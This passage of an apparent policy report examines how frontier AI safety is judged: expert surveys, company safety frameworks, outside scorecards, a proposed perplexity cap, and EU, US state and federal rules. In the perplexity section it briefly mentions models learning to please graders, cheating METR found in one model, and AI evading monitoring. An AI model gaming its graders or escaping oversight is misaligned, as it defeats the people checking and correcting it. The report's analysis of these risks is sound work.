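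The experts were firmer about red lines. They wanted the company to stop development and deployment if a model crosses one, until it no longer does (1.27). Someone would still have to turn each red line into a test. One proposal the paper cites would forbid AI systems from carrying out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses", but it doesn't give an amount. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the experts wanted companies to add safeguards (1.23), but they agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability (1.13).

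### How much of the disagreement comes from the wording?

Experts agreed less in the thresholds survey than in the 2023 survey, but the more specific questions are not the only possible explanation. The two surveys had different respondents, and some statements in the thresholds survey were alternatives to one another. No one could consistently agree both that there should be a single risk threshold and that there should be more than two tiers, so the design guaranteed some low scores. The best evidence that specific questions reduce agreement comes from within the thresholds survey, where broadly the same people supported a principle but hesitated over how to apply it.

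Some statements in the thresholds survey were also vague. The experts agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), by which the researchers meant that someone should update them often. But the word could also mean that a threshold should survive technical change, so a person who wanted to keep one number for ten years and a person who wanted a new one every six months could both have strongly agreed.

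Schuett, Choi and colleagues point out that they did not ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and that a survey made up entirely of statements about thresholds may suggest that they are. Some participants doubted that they are. Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 on the first question to about 113 on the last, so the later results may overrepresent people with more patience for the subject.

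### Who should act?

The largest of these studies dealt more with risks than with practices. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. This helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding, which a single round of multiple-choice questions cannot do.

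The experts rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models had a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had median ratings of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

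Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median. This is a loose test on a five-point scale, because with a median of 4, answers of "moderately", "highly" and "primarily" responsible would all count towards the consensus. Even so, the experts clearly assigned heavy responsibility both to developers and to the bodies that could judge them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask what a developer would have to do to meet that responsibility.

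Other recent work has collected practices directly from companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a conference that May, has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The report draws on what frontier developers describe as leading safety practices. Such a collection can be more concrete than a survey because companies can describe procedures they use, but it does not measure how many outside experts think those procedures are good enough.

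### Can a survey establish a best practice?

Best practices rest on informed recommendation, so surveying experts is a reasonable way to identify them. By this standard, the evidence for outside audits before release is good. These audits had very strong support in two samples, one full of company staff and one with hardly any, and they remained popular when respondents had to choose. A company that refused all outside audits could not plausibly claim that experts were undecided about them. But the surveys would be of little use in arguing against a company that gave its auditor three days and ordinary user access.

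Surveys can also show which ideas need more work. The high rate of "I don't know" answers on enterprise risk management suggests that the idea needs explaining. Restricting open-sourcing drew seven objections, which suggests that experts actually disagree about it. A standards body could use these results to decide where to start.

A survey of opinions cannot show that a practice works. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and a survey of doctors in 1960 would have recorded that advice. Studies of infant deaths later showed that it was dangerous. Uuk and colleagues therefore call for evidence on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes. For example, researchers could compare the serious failures found after release in models that had a long outside audit with those in models that had a short one or none. Companies may choose longer audits for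 riskier models, so researchers would have to allow for that.

AI specialists may be the right people to ask whether a test is reliable, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept, such as whether a better chatbot is worth a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. Respondents in both of Schuett's surveys seem to have agreed. Some in 2023 suggested that companies involve the public in deciding what risk is acceptable, and the experts in the thresholds survey wanted affected people on the panels. They were less keen on input from the general public (0.66), and some worried that people without technical knowledge would struggle to contribute.

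Researchers could get closer to usable criteria by asking about quantities and trade-offs in future surveys. They could ask for the minimum number of weeks evaluators need, rather than whether evaluators should have "sufficient" time. They could also ask whether respondents would keep to that minimum if it delayed a release. If most answers fell between four and eight weeks, a standards body would have a starting point, but if they ranged from two days to a year, it would know that experts disagree about how much time is "sufficient".

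*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the most promising ways to address them. The paper predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says the survey is worthwhile because it could reveal unexpected common ground.

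## Do company safety frameworks supply the missing criteria?

Developers cannot wait for experts to agree before deciding whether to release a model. Most large developers now decide under their own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These frameworks settle some points that the expert surveys left open, but companies mostly write their thresholds in a way that leaves room for judgement, and can change them later.

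### From promises to frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models inside and outside the company before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. The companies did not say what test result would stop a release. That October, days before its AI safety summit, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a catalogue of practices for companies to consider. One of them, "responsible capability scaling", came closer to a rule for stopping, because a company would decide in advance which dangerous abilities required which precautions.

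METR proposed company safety frameworks earlier in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to adopt them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks. Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to have one. But METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that accepted the Seoul commitments and had still not published a framework, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

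The newest American commitment is less detailed than the Seoul one. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The one-page accord asks for four layers of checks, including evaluators from outside the company and a board that supervises independently, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but said it was only "a start". Outsiders still have to read the companies' own frameworks to find anything resembling a pass mark.

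### How a framework works

A company begins with a threat, such as someone with a little scientific training who wants to spread a known disease. It defines a capability threshold by writing down what a model would have to do for that person. Testers then check whether the model has reached the threshold, for example by asking volunteers to plan laboratory work, half of them with the model's help and half without. If it has, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on biological questions and tighter security for the model's weights. Finally, somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

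OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds. When a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. When a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs them during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and described stronger monitoring and tighter security for the company's research systems. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the rating, the first of its kind. The public therefore learned about a dangerous ability before release, and could see which rule it had triggered.

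The framework was less firm than this suggests. On the day of the first disclosure, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. A company that revises its rules just as a model approaches their limits may be fixing faults the model has exposed or loosening the rules to accommodate it. Outsiders can judge which only if they can compare the old and new versions and read a reason for each change.

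The last step, the decision, is often the vaguest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *AI Safety Index* notes that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### One threshold in two wordings

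Most frameworks cover biological weapons, so that topic is a good one for comparing companies. The table shows the first level of concern at two companies, using the wording METR recorded in December 2025.

| | OpenAI, "High" | Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Who gets the help | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
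| What the help leads to | They can create a known threat | More expected harm "at severe scale" in set scenarios |
| Point of comparison | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

Both companies compare their models with a fixed baseline, a world without today's chatbots. This is better than comparing each model with the last one, but it is awkward to test because the volunteers working without the model would also have to avoid modern search engines, which have AI built in.

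In other respects the thresholds differ, so a model could meet one and not the other. Suppose a model helps a biology graduate grow a known pathogen that would make a few dozen people ill. That seems to meet OpenAI's threshold, but the harm may be too small for Google DeepMind's. Now suppose the model is useless to beginners but saves a modestly funded team of microbiologists a year of work on a known and much deadlier disease. That could meet Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's, which concerns novices.

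Google DeepMind's wording is closer to risk, because expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is and how bad it would be. But to apply it, someone has to estimate how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed. OpenAI's testers only have to find out what novices can do, which is easier to observe.

Companies can also use the same words to mean different things. Microsoft's "High" level covers help for a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a degree-type education in science or engineering, which is very nearly OpenAI's "novice". But Microsoft requires help with both developing and delivering the weapon, so a model that helped only with production could be High at OpenAI but not at Microsoft.

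None of these thresholds includes a number. OpenAI, for example, requires the help to be "meaningful". Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers produce a workable plan with the model, and 5 of 50 do so without it. Doubling the success rate could count as meaningful, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model made no difference. One company could therefore record a pass and another a fail on the same result, with both following their frameworks correctly.

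### What the frameworks share

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| When and how often to run evaluations | 9 |
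| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies say they will update their policies, but five do not commit to thorough elicitation. This is a serious gap because a company can stay below any threshold through weak testing. METR's counts also show only whether an element is present, so a firm promise of outside review and a stated intention to explore it both count as oversight.

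The most common threats in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, but the companies' lists differ. In December 2025 Google DeepMind also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Cohere, which sells to businesses, focused on risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a strict reading, a dangerous model would not meet that threshold if a rival already sold one just as dangerous.

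Most companies defend qualitative thresholds on principle. Microsoft's framework says they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. xAI and the coding company Magic rely much more on benchmark scores, which an auditor could check. But xAI's framework describes "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize", and the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. A numerical limit is of little use to an outsider if the company may release the model after breaching it.

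### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise in the field in its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. It said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment from the third version, released on 24 February. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call the third version the most significant update yet.

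Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. In the new policy, the company argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones carry on, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*. It also said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

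The old promise was valuable because it did not depend on other companies. The argument from competition is still reasonable in part, because a six-month pause at one company does not stop the others and may reduce that company's influence over them. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse a pause if well-funded rivals in several countries stop at the same time, on terms that everyone can verify, but no company will stop if each waits for the rest. The institute points out that nobody has defined what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

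Anthropic's admission about ambiguity matters more for criteria. If the company could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, its promise to pause was less firm than it looked. By this account, keeping the promise would have required better science as well as more courage.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" with graded goals, and regular risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on how the company selects outside reviewers, when they review and what access they get. An outsider can check whether a report appeared and whether a reviewer saw it, which is often easier than checking whether a model has reached a disputed level. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic has agreed to explain itself more and to face fewer consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close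 observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer saw any value in such promises from any company.

Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but an auditor who says Anthropic followed its policy now has to specify the version.

### Do different graders reach the same ranking?

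Several outside groups have tried to judge the companies. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises of 2023 into a scoring guide and applied it to the 16 companies that had made them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, so a company with a zero may still protect its weights well but choose not to describe how.

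SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses principles from older industries to rate how companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18.

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is the broadest of the three. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six categories, from test methods to whistleblowing. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in each category using evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June, and the institute averaged their grades.

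| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | C− |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The graders rank the companies in a fairly similar order. SaferAI's ranking matches the institute's grades for safety frameworks a year later, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. The rankings are similar partly because both use the same four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The White House study used quite different criteria and put OpenAI first rather than Anthropic.

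The ranking also varies by category. Meta is fourth overall, but it falls below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms. xAI does better than both Chinese companies on safety frameworks, although it ranks below them overall. Although neither Z.ai nor Alibaba Cloud has published a framework, both received a D− in that category, mainly because of the rules China imposes on them.

The graders' agreement is less convincing because all three relied heavily on what the companies publish, which gives an advantage to companies that write a great deal. The institute also surveyed the companies, and the five that answered are the top five in its table. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company with very safe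 models could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's campaign.

The seven reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely they agreed. Letter grades can also make small differences look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one with a score of 2.28, short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The gap between the top company's 2.66 and the bottom company's 0.33 is too wide to explain this way.

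Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. These reviewers might grade more harshly than others would, particularly on "existential safety", where no company got more than a D+. Harsher grading would affect the companies' grades more than their ranking.

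Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the controls they need, and that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company protects its safeguards from being trained away, which is very hard once anybody can download the weights. But publishing a safety framework doesn't require closed weights, and Mistral agreed at Seoul to produce one.

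Even a perfect scorecard would leave models unranked, because it ranks companies. The institute's reviewers told nearly every leading company to make its thresholds measurable but did not propose measurements.

### A common yardstick

OpenAI proposed a criterion on 22 November 2026. Its chief scientist argued in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

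Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model to guess the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of writing. They then show it text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text has four tokens and the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1.

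Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.04 in this example. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and has since dropped below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Over the course of this seemingly small drop, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and new results in mathematics.

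Under the proposal, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

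Perplexity avoids several problems that spoil other tests. Testers do not need to write clever instructions or choose the right tools, and the model has no task to cheat on. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would also account for better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) includes a reaction from a METR employee who made much the same point.

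Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, summarised by the Japanese site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026): it misses what models learn after pretraining, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a cap could push them towards a more dangerous kind of training.

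After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for good results on tasks such as writing software. Kaplan's figures show how much this can add. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

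A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have given companies a strong incentive to invest in reinforcement learning. Kaplan writes that this "may be a more dangerous path", in a passage quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A highly rewarded model may learn to please whoever is grading it, and the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is a mild example of what that can look like.

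A cap on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared openly released reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

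The number is also hard to compare between companies, because each one measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its average loss per token is 1.0. If the second divides it into 125, its average is 0.8. Purely because of how the text was divided, the second model looks better by about as much as OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-3.5. For now, outsiders can compare how steeply each company's curve falls, but not the loss values themselves.

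Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve that part of the problem. Choosing the text is harder. A public text would allow comparison, but it would soon leak into training data, as SWE-bench Verified did. A company could avoid this by using private code, but then nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement. An independent body could keep a secret text and run every company's model on it, if the companies gave it access to their models straight after pretraining.

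The companies would still have to choose the limit. Pachocki does not say where the first one should be, and past results give little guidance because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The companies would also have to define the monitoring milestone that would let them pass the limit. Kaplan would rather track several things together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to what he most wants to prevent, which is AI improving itself without human oversight, but they are also much harder to measure than loss.

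## What do laws and official standards now require?

Governments could set the limits that companies have not agreed on. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly published a standard. Most of these documents prescribe a process in which developers test their models, keep records and report incidents. They include much less about what to measure and almost nothing about what result is good enough.

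| Document | Legal force | Process | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Yes | "State of the art" tools, not named | None |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Yes, in detail | Developer's choice | Developer's choice, but it must have one |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Yes | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
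| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Yes | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Yes | User's choice | User's choice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Yes | User's choice | User's choice, but it must have one |

### Europe's missing protocols

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft and evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes systemic risk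 when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rule on evaluation would be demanding if the standardised protocols existed. When the duties took effect, no European standards body had adopted a protocol for testing whether a model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. A provider that wanted to run such a test could find research papers, rivals' reports and private test sets.

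The Act's drafters expected harmonised standards to fill such gaps. The Commission requests these from European standards bodies, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of the bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on the standards, some of them until August 2028. The 2023 request concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, so it would not have produced a test for frontier models even if the standards had been finished on time.

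Providers of general-purpose models can use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

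The safety chapter comes closer to setting a pass mark than anything else in force. It requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define "measurable" tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The company must also justify where it sets the limit of acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and hold back a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

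Each company still sets its own thresholds, though, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both meet the code's requirements with different thresholds for biological weapons. The code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice. To apply the definition of best practice, a regulator first has to find out what the providers agree on.

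The code has firmer rules on outside testing. Signatories must have independent evaluators examine a model, unless it is no riskier than a similar model that has already passed, or the company looked early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field has few evaluators. The deadlines for reporting incidents are firmer still, and setting them required no advance in the science of evaluation. A company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

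Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only if this helps to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator may therefore know a company's pass marks while the public does not.

### California and New York: keeping your own rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company that broke its own framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, used to risk mainly bad publicity. Because SB 53 makes compliance a legal duty, each violation can now bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

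The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Expert surveys suggest that such consensus exists mostly for general statements. A company only has to describe its approach, so it could truthfully write that it found no consensus to incorporate. It must also describe its thresholds, which it chooses itself, and how it uses outside assessors, though the law doesn't require it to hire any.

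Liability also gives a company a reason to promise less. A court could enforce a promise to withhold any model that lets a tenth of novices plan a biological attack, but could do very little with xAI's list of measures that the company "may utilize". SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement is still useful because OpenAI, which was revising its Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the Critical threshold, must publicly justify any material change.

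The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable, as they do in negligence cases, but the act would have set a standard that a model could fail. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The amended act specifies neither a measure nor a pass mark for models, whereas New York City's hiring law does specify a measure.

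### What a certificate covers

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and applies to all kinds of AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. Each organisation sets and documents its own.

Under the framework, if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", such as catastrophic risks, the organisation should safely halt work on it and withdraw it from use until it can manage those risks well enough (quoted in Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*). But the organisation itself decides which levels are unacceptable.

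Barrett and Newman's team at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted NIST's framework for general-purpose models. Their profile sets several steps as minimum expectations, including red teaming, setting thresholds for unacceptable risk, and reassessing the risks before each major decision to go ahead. It also keeps NIST's requirement that an organisation document any risks it will not or cannot measure. An auditor could check for this list, which should be long for a frontier model.

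NIST's later guidance deals more directly with testing. A draft on the misuse of powerful models, which it revised in January 2025, sets out how a developer should forecast dangerous abilities, test for them and manage the results. Another draft, from January 2026, explains how to choose an automated benchmark that fits the purpose, run it, and analyse and report the scores. This could settle some arguments about procedure, such as whether two companies gave their models the same number of attempts, but the draft doesn't specify what score would make a model safe to release.

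ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and checks through which an organisation handles AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it offers certification. The organisation must set criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", assess its systems against them, and correct what goes wrong. A certifier then checks that the organisation does this. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

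Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in 2025. It adds AI requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what auditors must know and how much time they must spend on an audit. This partly addresses the question of how auditors themselves are checked. But the certificate covers a developer's management system, not any particular model. It shows that the developer follows an orderly process for deciding which risks to accept, though the developer may still accept too many.

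### A federal test that nobody outside can read

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The main federal document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could submit their models.

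In outline, a company with a promising model would ask the government whether it counts as a covered model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The company and the government would choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, could fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

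The United States now has an official measure and threshold for cyberattacks, but the benchmarks don't cover biological weapons or loss of control. The threshold determines which models the government examines, but the order describes no result that would keep a model off the market. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The White House says in the order that it will not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", which it says it has removed, but that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. It aims to address both by cooperating with companies. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the order is voluntary in form but contains "significant institutional architecture", and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before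 release.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had shown the framework to selected technology companies. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

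Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The first 132 pages it received were almost entirely blanked out, as Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October the government refused to release any of a further 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of them, which is the best public evidence of what exists:

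- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July 2026.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from May discusses the legal authority for it.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The dates in the index suggest that officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. The index does not show which companies take part, which models the framework covers or what it requires of those companies.

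To defend withholding the records, the government argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", that the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and that the law protects presidential communications and legal advice. The national security argument is strong for the test questions, because a published benchmark soon leaks into training data, and tasks that show how to break into important systems would help attackers.

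The case for secrecy is weaker for the rest of the procedure. Without seeing any test questions, a developer could learn who decides, how long the decision takes, what the government may do with the model and how to challenge a mistake. The government says it cannot separate any releasable passages from the secret ones. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on it.

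The coalition that wrote to the White House also argued that secrecy favours the largest companies, which have seen the rules, over competitors that have to guess at them. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret criteria are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists similarly objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

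A secret test could still make the public safer if the NSA's testers find a dangerous ability and the company acts on the finding. It does much less for accountability, because a hospital that later buys the model cannot tell whether the model did well, did badly or fell below the threshold.

### How independent is the government's own evaluator?

The government already had a civilian body for testing AI, a Commerce Department centre that began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, which by May 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The June order does not mention CAISSI. Commerce has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the NSA decides which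 models the order covers.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a weak institution. The centre, CAISI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

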